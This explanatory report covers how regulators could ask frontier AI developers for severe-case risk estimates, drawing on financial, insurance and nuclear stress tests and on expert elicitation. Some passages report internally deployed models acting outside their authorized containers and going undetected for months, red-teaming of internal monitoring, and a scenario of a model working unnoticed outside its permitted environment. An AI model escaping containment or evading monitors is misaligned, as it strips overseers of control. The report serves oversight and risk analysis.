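# Asking frontier AI developers for severe-case risk estimates through stress-test scenarios

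## What is a severe-case estimate, and why ask developers for one?

A severe-case risk estimate is a figure for how much harm an unlikely, bad event would cause. Bank and insurance regulators regularly collect such figures from firms. They write a scenario, a set of events that every firm must assume, and each firm works out what it would lose. A regulator could ask for similar estimates from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them). No regulator appears to have done so in full by December 2026. Experience with the method therefore comes from finance and insurance, while in AI there has so far been some scattered reporting and a number of proposals.

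Suppose a regulator writes to three developers. An attacker, the letter stipulates, uses an AI model to find and exploit a flaw at a large cloud provider and takes down all its US services. A quarter of the service comes back within 18 hours and the last quarter after a week. Each developer must give two numbers for the economic damage. The answers, invented here, might look like this:

| Developer | Central estimate | 95th percentile |
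|---|---|---|
| A | $4 billion | $15 billion |
| B | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| C | $5 billion | $90 billion |

The central estimate is the median, so developer B thinks the damage is as likely to be above $5 billion as below it. The 95th percentile is a tail estimate, which the damage should exceed one time in twenty. B and C agree on the central estimate, but their tail estimates differ by a factor of more than four, perhaps because C assumed that payment systems and hospitals would fail along with the cloud. A regulator who asked only for a central estimate would have missed this disagreement.

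All six figures are conditional estimates. They take the attack as given, and they carry no information about whether it will happen.

Insurers already answer a question much like this one. In its 2026 data call (a standard request for figures that goes to many firms at once), the U.S. Treasury asked them to estimate their losses from a combined attack in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over the data centers of Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The provider's services return a quarter at a time, after 18, 36, 72 and 168 hours. The Treasury set the level of physical damage, from total loss within 100 meters of the explosion to 25% between 300 and 500 meters, but each insurer picks the cloud provider whose outage would cost it the most. The firms report their projected losses and the part they would claim from the federal terrorism insurance program,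 but they do not have to give a probability for the scenario.

### How bad, and how likely

A government can learn a lot about how large a bill it might face from the size of the loss alone, without a probability. But a regulator who wants to compare this risk with others, or to say how much risk is too much, also needs to know how likely the loss is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. They cite US aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which a regulator can apply only with an estimate of how likely those failures are.

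Insurers combine size and likelihood in the exceedance probability, the chance that harm passes a stated size within a stated period. If X is the loss, the exceedance probability at a level x is P(X > x). An actuarial paper, *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), works through a toy case in which at most one hurricane can strike in a year:

| Hurricane | Chance per year | Loss if it strikes | Chance per year of a loss this large or larger |
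|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15 million | 0.30% |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8 million | 0.90% |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5 million | 1.99% |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3 million | 4.93% |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1 million | 8.73% |

The last column is cumulative from the top down, since a loss of at least 5 million can come from a category 3, 4 or 5 storm. The figures are slightly lower than plain sums because the paper's formula treats the storms as independent. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an average loss of 278,000 a year. The category 5 storm contributes 45,000 of that and the category 1 storm 40,000, so the average barely distinguishes a rare catastrophe from a common nuisance.

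Someone who believes this table would estimate a median loss of 3 million if a hurricane strikes, with a 95th percentile of 8 million. The same person would estimate a median loss of zero for next year, because 91 years in 100 have no hurricane. Two firms with identical beliefs could therefore answer "3 million" and "zero" merely because they read the question differently.

The same arithmetic applies to the cloud attack. Developer C estimates a 5% chance of damage above $90 billion if the attack happens. If the attack has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the chance that it causes more than $90 billion in damage that year is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If the chance of an attack is 0.1%, the result is 1 in 20,000. C gives the regulator the same answer in both cases, because its estimate assumes the attack happens. A full exceedance probability for $90 billion would also have to include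 every other way of causing that much damage, which a single scenario can't cover.

A conditional question can also fix the size of the harm and leave the probability for the forecaster to estimate. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives a worked example. The condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 with general access for outside programmers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecaster estimates the probability that a biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. This form suits release decisions because the condition is a choice that somebody controls, whereas the cloud scenario suits planning for an event that no defender would choose.

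### What a developer could estimate

In the example, the developers had to estimate harm to society in dollars, which may not be the best thing to ask them. The cost of a cloud outage depends on which businesses rely on the provider and which of them have working backups, and an insurer with thousands of cyber policies probably knows more about that than an AI company.

Developers know more about their own models than regulators do. A regulator could ask a developer when one of its models will be able to carry out the attack without expert help, in the median case and in the fastest case the developer thinks possible. The severe-case estimate is then an early date instead of a large sum. Or the regulator could ask how many of a hundred serious attempts to misuse the model for such an attack would get past the filters and account checks, and how long staff would take to notice.

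Harm depends on several factors, including the model's capabilities and the developer's safeguards, which is a reason to ask about each separately. A developer might report low harm because it thinks its models are too weak to cause more, or because it trusts its safeguards. But the next model may be capable enough, and the safeguards may fail as soon as someone finds a good way around them. The regulator couldn't tell from a single dollar figure which of these to watch.

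None of the pieces is easy to estimate. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that capabilities were easier to evaluate than risk, and that risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised companies to use risk estimates to help set capability limits, and to rely mainly on those limits. Measuring capabilities has since become harder, at least for the strongest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

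A severe-case estimate differs from red-teaming, although both can involve questions about safeguards. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". A red team attacks an existing system and records what it does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. A severe-case estimate uses judgment or modelling to try to estimate how often real attackers would find such vulnerabilities and what damage would follow, and it can cover an AI model that does not exist yet. Red-team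 results are useful evidence for the estimate, but Abaluck worries about relying on them alone, because a dangerous change may already have happened by the time a test reveals it.

The term "stress test" can be confusing because it has two meanings. When Charnock and colleagues want developers to say how they have "stress tested" their safeguards, they mean red-teaming, or attempts to fool the monitors. In a supervisory stress test, a regulator instead sets a severe scenario and measures its effect on each firm.

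### Why ask the companies at all

Developers have much of the relevant information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they know what safety problems came up during training and how their models did on internal tests, and that they keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than their public ones. Outsiders can't rebuild these systems to check them, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

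Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff use heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (longer tasks that the model carries out largely by itself). The company has no plans to release it. A regulator who tested every Anthropic product on the market would learn nothing directly about Model 2, but any estimate of what Anthropic's models will do next year should take it into account.

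A tail estimate also depends heavily on how a company uses such a model. If a model rewrites parts of its successor's training code for days with little review, a fault in the model has more time to do damage. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how long internal models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have commercial and security reasons not to publish these details, so under the proposal they would send them privately to regulators or auditors and give the public a summary. Rules in California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, but they don't specify exactly what developers must disclose.

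Some outsiders do get access to internal information. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared an unpublished internal review of its own risk report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. This shows that a company can share such material under agreed terms, though the reviewer depends on what the company chooses to share.

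Incidents are the clearest example of knowledge that developers hold privately. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had internal warning signs weeks before a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 2, 2026, US congressman Greg Casar complained to Anthropic that it had not answered a question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. That count is the natural starting point for estimating how often containment will fail, and only the company can produce it.

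The developer may not have the count, though. Anthropic said, according to Casar (2026), that the earliest of three security incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. So a developer's advantage extends only to what it has looked for. A regulator who asks for an estimate should probably also ask what records the developer searched to make it.

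The other reason for care is that the company answering also creates the risk, and a high answer can hurt its interests. Under Abaluck's proposal, a high enough forecast would most naturally trigger a pause in frontier development. The harm from an answer that is too low falls largely on other people. Many of AI's potential harms hit third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Koessler and colleagues list an incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the drawbacks of risk thresholds. These incentives are a reason to suspect low estimates, but it would take evidence to establish whether developers' figures actually are too low. This could happen without anyone lying, because a tail estimate rests on dozens of judgment calls and a company could settle most of them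 in its own favor.

Abaluck would avoid this problem by having an outside agency produce the estimates instead of the company. The agency would run AI forecasting models with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. He wants the models checked against human forecasters first, and he concedes that a developer might hide information from the models. His scheme therefore depends on complete records, as a questionnaire does, although leaving something out of the records might be harder than skewing an estimate.

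### The 2009 bank exercise

Bank regulators faced the same difficulty in 2009, and they asked the banks anyway. Stress testing was then mostly a tool that large banks used on themselves (Tarullo, 2024, *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*). During the financial crisis, US regulators told the 19 largest bank holding companies to estimate their losses over two years, once for the recession that forecasters expected and once for a worse one. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, called it a "what-if" exercise and not a forecast. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks checking the submissions for over-optimistic assumptions and other faults, and replaced the banks' figures with their own where they disagreed. They concluded that the worse recession could cost the 19 firms about $600 billion in 2009 and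 2010, and that ten of them needed a larger capital buffer. The exercise helped to restore confidence in the banks, and in 2010 Congress made such tests an annual requirement. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, attributes part of its credibility to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to rescue any bank that did badly. This left the regulators free to find large losses. It is not obvious what would provide a similar backstop if an AI developer reported an alarming estimate.

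## How is a severe scenario written?

The regulator's letter about the cloud attack looks specific, but it leaves a good deal for the developers to fill in. The writer of a scenario has seven choices to make, and the letter settles only some of them:

| Choice | What the letter fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | An AI model can find the flaw | Which model, and which safeguards are on |
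| Trigger | An attacker exploits the flaw | Whether the attacker has expert help |
| Path | Service returns in stages over a week | Whether customers lose data for good |
| Severity | All the provider's US services go down | Whether a second provider has the same flaw |
| Time horizon | Nothing | Whether to count damage for a week or two years |
| Scope | Economic damage | Whether to count losses abroad and knock-on failures |
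| Responses | Nothing | Whether the developer or the government steps in |

The differences in the scope row could alone explain developer C's high tail estimate. If the letter had specified which knock-on failures all three developers should count, the gap between B and C would have shown that they disagreed about the damage.

A scenario about fast AI progress needs the same choices. It might start from a date and a list of what the best models can do. The trigger could be a developer automating most of its research, and the path would describe what the models can do at three-month intervals after that.

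It is easy to forget to specify how a developer may respond to the scenario, and the response can change the estimate a lot. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 banks wrote their own geopolitical crises and worked out how they would cope. The banks could assume changes in interest rates but no government support beyond what governments had already approved. Among the banks, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends and 40% planned to sell loan portfolios or other assets. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but the ECB warned that such actions may work less well if many banks try them at once. Similarly, several AI developers could assume that they would hire outside security experts within a day, when there are only enough experts for one or two companies. It seems best to ask each developer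 for one estimate that assumes no response and another that includes its response.

### Five parts of a question

Abaluck wants conditional questions to be as precise as contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on an outcome and somebody has to decide who won. He lists five parts that every question must specify. The table below splits his GPT-7 example into these parts, and the last column shows what could go wrong if that part were missing.

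| Part | Abaluck's example | What firms might assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for outside programmers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | One assumes strict customer checks, another assumes none |
| Outcome and size | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | One counts any outbreak, another only a pandemic |
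| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | One looks a year ahead, another ten |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world | One counts only US deaths |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for" cause (without it, no incident) or a substantial one | One counts every attacker who used GPT-7, another only those who needed it |

Suppose two developers agree that there is a 0.1% chance per year of such an incident by an attacker who has used GPT-7, and that a quarter of these attackers would have failed without it. If the question has no deadline and doesn't define the model's role, one developer might count every such attack over ten years and answer 1%. The other might count one year and only the attackers who needed the model, and answer 0.025%. Their answers would differ by a factor of 40.

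Even Abaluck's version leaves gaps. The deadline is fixed but the deployment date isn't, so a forecaster who expects a release in January 2028 allows 17 months for a disaster, while one who expects it in late May allows 12. "But-for" and "substantial" are different standards, and investigators might never be able to establish either. The question also doesn't specify whether forecasters should assume that OpenAI would withdraw the model after a smaller incident.

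Conditional forecasts can also mislead a regulator. OpenAI would be more likely to skip the safeguards if its tests had shown that GPT-7 was bad at biology, so a forecaster who hears that OpenAI skipped them may infer that the model is weak and give a low probability. A regulator would be wrong to conclude from this that the safeguards were unnecessary. Writing the model's abilities into the condition would remove part of the problem. A regulator wants to know how the risk would change under each possible measure, and Abaluck agrees that this matters more for decisions. He settles for conditional forecasts because the change in risk depends so heavily on the details of the measure. These forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which action.

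### Choosing the severity

One way to set a scenario's severity is to base it on a past crisis. The ECB told its banks to imagine a crisis that cut their core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. (The ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its risk-weighted assets.) This was somewhat worse than a typical bad year. The ECB had looked at EU banking sectors that lost capital in some year of the past 15 to 20, and found a median loss of about 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points.

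A regulator can also pick a percentile. For example, with enough decades of unemployment data, it can specify a rise that has been exceeded in only one year in a hundred. The ECB used historical percentiles to judge how severe the banks' own scenarios were. Where neither method works, experts have to decide what counts as "severe but plausible".

AI doesn't have the history of catastrophes needed to calculate a median or find the worst 1%, as the first two methods do. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve system, which has plenty of experience with stress tests, built a detailed mathematical model of how failures could spread among AI agents that share an underlying model. All the numbers in their mathematical model are illustrative, and they call fitting it to real data the central open problem.

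Some parts of an AI scenario can be based on past data. Developers have several years of test scores, so a regulator could define fast progress as a repeat of the fastest year so far, or as twice that pace. Test scores don't help set the number of deaths or the size of the economic damage, so the regulator has to rely on expert judgment for those. But experts may find an event implausible simply because nothing like it has happened.

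### Events that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts tend to look only at the observed ones. The paper calls this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the habit of treating the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen. It proposes that people keep writing new disaster stories, so that fewer events remain unimagined, and that specialists put numbers on each story.

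In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed narrative and sends it to a community of underwriters, who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and starts on the next narrative. The procedure is modeled on the terrorism data call in which the Treasury once asked insurers about a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. In the paper's AI version, a terrorist gets the design of a nerve agent from an AI model, makes the agent in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. Before the subway shuts down, 5,000 people ride in those cars.

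A useful story also has a step where somebody could have prevented the loss. In the subway case, a monitoring system might flag the questions the terrorist asks the AI model. If the underwriters price the story both with and without the monitoring, the difference is a rough estimate of what the monitoring is worth.

This detail makes the loss easier to estimate but the probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023 was practically zero. An underwriter can sensibly estimate only the chance of any attack of roughly that kind, and the story doesn't define how similar an attack has to be to count. If two stories stand for overlapping sets of attacks, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice.

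Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the scenarios and estimate their likelihood. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe vivid is probably not the best judge of how likely it is, and a separate group of underwriters can read the story skeptically and assign it a low frequency. In the case of AI, a developer who wrote its own scenarios could also choose ones that its safeguards handle well, so outsiders should probably write most of them, with technical advice from the developers.

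The paper also has a formal result, that analysts who don't speculate in this way underestimate the expected loss. For one type of catastrophe, the shortfall per year is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the underwriters' estimate of how many such events happen per year, ξ is their estimate of the average loss, and π is the share of this risk that an ordinary analyst would have noticed anyway. Say the underwriters expect one event per century with a loss of $50 billion, and the analyst notices a fifth of the risk. The underwriters' expected loss is then $500 million a year and the analyst's is $100 million, so the shortfall is $400 million.

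This formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. The paper simply assumes that the analyst can't do better than the underwriters. But suppose the underwriters are wrong and the event happens once in a thousand years, so the true expected loss is $50 million a year. The analyst is then off by $50 million and the underwriters by $450 million, yet the formula still gives the analyst a "bias" of $400 million.

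Other assumptions also favor the result. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. If the underwriters all err in the same direction, more rounds of speculation won't correct them. The paper also assumes, without deriving it, that writers and underwriters are independent. Its argument that separating the two roles curbs panic requires the underwriters' errors about frequency to shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger, which is far from obvious. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. In that case, someone who ignores the exercise may be the one who avoids a false alarm.

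The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently of each other. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster, for example after someone publishes a new exploit, but they expect their main conclusion to hold anyway. Clustering still matters a lot for a tail estimate, because it makes the worst years worse for a given average number of attacks.

A good new scenario can add a type of disaster that is missing from everyone's list of risks because nobody has thought of it. This reason for writing new scenarios doesn't really depend on the formula. The mathematics also can't settle whether underwriters can put sensible numbers on a scenario.

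### Starting from the failure

A regulator can also fix the outcome and have each firm find the events that would lead to it, which is called a reverse stress test. In the ECB's 2026 exercise, every bank had to reach the same loss of capital, but the events they chose varied widely and included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. A single scenario from the ECB could hardly have covered so many weaknesses.

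But this approach makes the answers hard to compare. Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to lose the 300 basis points. Those banks may have been safer, or their models may have responded too little to the shocks, and we can't tell which from the size of the shock. The ECB also told readers not to compare the results with those of its regular stress tests, where every bank faces the same scenario.

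For AI, the regulator might ask the developer to assume that one of its internal models has worked outside its permitted environment for a month without anyone noticing. The developer would have to describe the most credible way for this to happen. Its answer would show which controls it trusts least, so the regulator wouldn't have to guess the weak point in advance. However, AI has no common measure like a bank's capital ratio, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. The regulator would therefore have to pick a few concrete failures and accept that each would be worse for some companies than for others.

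Nuclear regulators in Europe took a different approach after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, in which an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to a Japanese plant and several reactors melted down. ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* describes the stress tests as a targeted reassessment of safety margins. Plant operators had to examine earthquakes, floods and other events that could disable several safety functions at once. They received their instructions in June 2011 and reported at the end of October, according to Pistner's *EU-Stresstest* (2015). National regulators then checked the reports, and experts from other countries reviewed the regulators' work.

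The French regulator's order, ASN (2011), and the specification from its Belgian counterpart, FANC, both required the operators to assume that their lines of defense failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". A plant would lose its outside power, then its backup power, and also its main source of cooling. These scenarios were meant to find "cliff edges", where a small further step makes things suddenly much worse. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* gives the example of backup batteries running out. Operators also had to work out how long they had before damage to the fuel became unavoidable.

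This method suits AI rather well because it doesn't require probabilities. A regulator could tell a developer to assume that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, then that the filters fail, and then that the account checks miss the attacker. At each stage, the developer would report which obstacles remain and how long its staff would take to notice. Theft of the model is a possible cliff edge, because a developer can shut down its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's. Some of these detection times would come from records, such as the three months that one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed.

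The nuclear tests had gaps, though. They left out terrorism, which EU governments handled separately. Pistner notes that they focused on the plants' robustness rather than on revising the design basis, the set of events a plant must be built to withstand. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests ignored aging equipment and design faults. An AI stress test could have a similar gap if it covered each safeguard in turn but not the possibility that the model's training had gone wrong.

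### What a scenario can teach the regulator

It might seem that a regulator should always ask about the worst case it can think of. Parlatore and Philippon (2023), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, explain why this can backfire. They treat a scenario as a question whose answer tells the regulator something about a bank's exposures, meaning how much it loses when, say, house prices fall by a given amount. In simplified form, a bank's reported loss is

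y = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + error

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shocks the regulator chooses, perhaps to economic growth and house prices, and x₁ and x₂ are the bank's unknown exposures to them. A bigger shock makes the exposure show up more clearly in the reported loss, but it also increases the error because it is further from anything in the bank's data.

Parlatore and Philippon fitted the model to US banks. In their adverse scenario, the loss rate on loans rises by 3 percentage points, with a typical error of 1 point. In the severely adverse scenario, it rises by 5 points, with a typical error of 2.3 points, so the error grows from a third of the extra loss to almost half. The most informative scenarios were between one and two historical standard deviations worse than normal, which is bad but far from catastrophic.

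These figures don't carry over to AI, and the model simply assumes that errors eventually grow faster than the shocks, though that assumption is plausible for AI too. A developer can probably say something useful about an AI system somewhat better than its current best one, but very little about one that does a century of research in a year. From an estimate for such a system, the regulator would mostly learn how the company guesses. For cases that extreme, the nuclear approach looks more promising than a dollar figure.

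The equation also shows why one scenario isn't enough. With two unknown exposures, the regulator can't tell from a single reported loss which of them caused it. *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that a single scenario can miss vulnerabilities, and looks for a small set that captures most of the risk. An AI regulator could pair a scenario in which a much stronger model has working safeguards with one in which today's model has none. Comparing the answers would help to distinguish the danger of new capabilities from that of failed safeguards.

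Parlatore and Philippon assume that banks answer truthfully but may not volunteer information the regulator doesn't ask for. They argue that lying would require the help of many employees, and that the regulator can spot a bank whose figures are much more optimistic than other banks' figures. They acknowledge that staff may look harder for mistakes in a model that predicts large losses than in one that predicts small ones, but they think the regulator can infer the average bias and correct for it. Inferring the bias would be harder with only a handful of AI developers and no past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

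The value of the answers depends on what the regulator can do with them. Parlatore and Philippon find that the information adds little if the regulator can only raise or lower a bank's overall capital requirement, but is worth about ten times as much if it can also order the bank to cut a specific risk. By the same logic, an AI regulator that can require better account checks should write a scenario in which those checks fail. A question is also less valuable when the regulator is so sure of a danger that it would act regardless of the answer.

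## How does a scenario become central and tail numbers?

When a developer receives a scenario, it is usually better to split the path to harm into steps, ask experts for a median and a high percentile at each step, combine the answers while allowing for correlations between steps, and report the whole range. If the developer instead asked its chief scientist for two dollar figures, nobody could check them, because the assumptions behind them would be hidden.

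*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) breaks the risk of AI misuse into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The paper then divides the chance of success further. For example, an attacker might have a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then reaching the important machines and a 20% chance of then encrypting them. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. If the attacker can try two independent routes with chances a and b, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

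Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each estimate easier and shows where attackers get stuck. But a long list of steps leaves out routes that a real attacker might find, and two experts may picture different attacks when they estimate the same step. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step once an expert can sensibly estimate it. For simplicity, they give unlisted routes a probability of zero, which lowers their estimates.

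The rest of the calculation is easier to follow with an example. A developer estimates the harm from AI-assisted attacks on power companies, and its experts give these invented figures:

| Quantity | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $1 billion | $20 billion |

### Asking a panel

Specialists call this kind of questioning expert elicitation. US nuclear regulators use it to estimate the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes. The main methods differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in how the organizers combine their answers.

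In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each expert makes a private estimate before the discussion and another after it, and the organizers combine the second estimates. For each estimate, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two ends. A statistician can fit a curve to an answer such as "10 to 40 attempts, probably 20, and I'm 70% sure" and read off a 95th percentile. People tend to do better when they choose their own confidence level than when they have to give a 90% range.

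SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, ends with a single curve that the whole group accepts. After the experts make private estimates and discuss them, a facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard all the arguments would believe. This forces the experts to address each other's reasons, though a confident speaker can sway the group. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) describes three elicitation protocols and the pros and cons of each.

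The statistician Roger Cooke's method gives some experts more weight than others. The experts answer about ten extra questions from their field whose true answers the organizers know or will soon learn. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. The accuracy score is the probability that somebody with correct percentiles would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did:

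accuracy = P(χ²₃ > 2n × I), where I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, the pᵢ are the four expected shares, the sᵢ are the observed shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference for judging such deviations. An expert whose ten true values fall into the four bands as 1, 4, 5 and 0 scores 0.68. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 gave 90% ranges that missed the true value six times out of ten, and scores 0.002. The method multiplies this accuracy score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights the experts by the result.

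Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies. They set the performance weights using 80% of the test questions and scored both methods on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 studies, which is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at this, although Cooke was testing his own method. However, the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the average accuracy score was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43 against 0.54). A regulator who cares mostly about the bad tail might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

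However the organizers set the weights, they should average the experts' probabilities rather than their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the combined answer across both ranges. It can also improve the central estimate. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true answer, 200.

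### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts' ranges miss the true value far more often than they should. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts had an accuracy score above 5%, the usual cutoff in statistics. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that the true values for 6,761 forecasts from the same collection of studies clustered in the experts' lowest and highest percentiles.

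In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions with known answers. The true value fell outside the expert's 90% range in about 40% of the 320 cases, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated ranges. It was above the expert's 95th percentile in about 19% of cases, so their 95th percentiles were closer to 80th percentiles.

The experts also made the same mistakes. On one question, the truth was at or beyond the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in where the truth fell in the experts' distributions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Adding more experts of the same kind would therefore have helped very little. AI developers could have the same problem, because their staff read the same papers and have often worked at each other's companies. If five developers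 gave similar answers, they could all be relying on one shared assumption rather than making independent judgments.

All of these questions had answers that somebody could look up. The experts presumably knew less about events that had never happened, so there is no reason to expect their ranges for those events to be better.

### Multiplying the pieces

The power company example needs a curve for each input. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It can't go below zero and it has a long upper tail. For a lognormal, the median and the 95th percentile fix the whole curve, with a spread of

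σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645

When independent lognormal quantities are multiplied together, their medians multiply and their squared spreads add. The median expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $0.2 billion a year. The 95th percentile is larger than the median by a factor of

exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 20)²) ≈ 36

because the three inputs' 95th percentiles are 3, 5 and 20 times their medians. This makes it about $7.1 billion. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or about $2.1 billion. The mean is ten times the median, so a regulator who asks for "the expected loss" without specifying which one can get answers that differ by a factor of ten from people who agree on everything.

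A tempting shortcut is to multiply the three 95th percentiles: 60 attempts, a 5% chance and $20 billion give $60 billion. With independent inputs, the chance that the expected annual loss is above $60 billion is only about 1 in 230. The shortcut gives the right 95th percentile only if all three inputs move together perfectly. The results depend a lot on how closely they move:

| How the inputs move | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
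|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $0.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms | $0.2 billion | $13 billion | $23 billion |
| All together | $0.2 billion | $82 billion | $60 billion |

In the last row, a few extreme cases pull the mean above the 95th percentile. The median is the same in every row, so readers cannot tell from it which assumption a developer made.

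Assuming the inputs are independent seems too optimistic, because a more capable AI model would probably attract more attackers, help more of them succeed and let them do more damage. One way to handle this is to draw a value for the common cause, the AI model's capability, and then draw the other inputs given that value. If nobody can identify the common cause, a copula can help. A copula is a mathematical function that links separate probability curves with a chosen amount of dependence and leaves each curve unchanged. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list copulas among the tools for AI risk and complain that published attempts to quantify the risk tend to overlook dependence. Murray and colleagues make their estimates depend on the AI model's capability, but they leave out any remaining link between the chance of success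 and the number of attackers.

Most calculations don't have a simple formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every input, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. In 10,000 runs, the 95th percentile is roughly the 500th largest result. Murray and colleagues take all the inputs in a run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high figures stay together.

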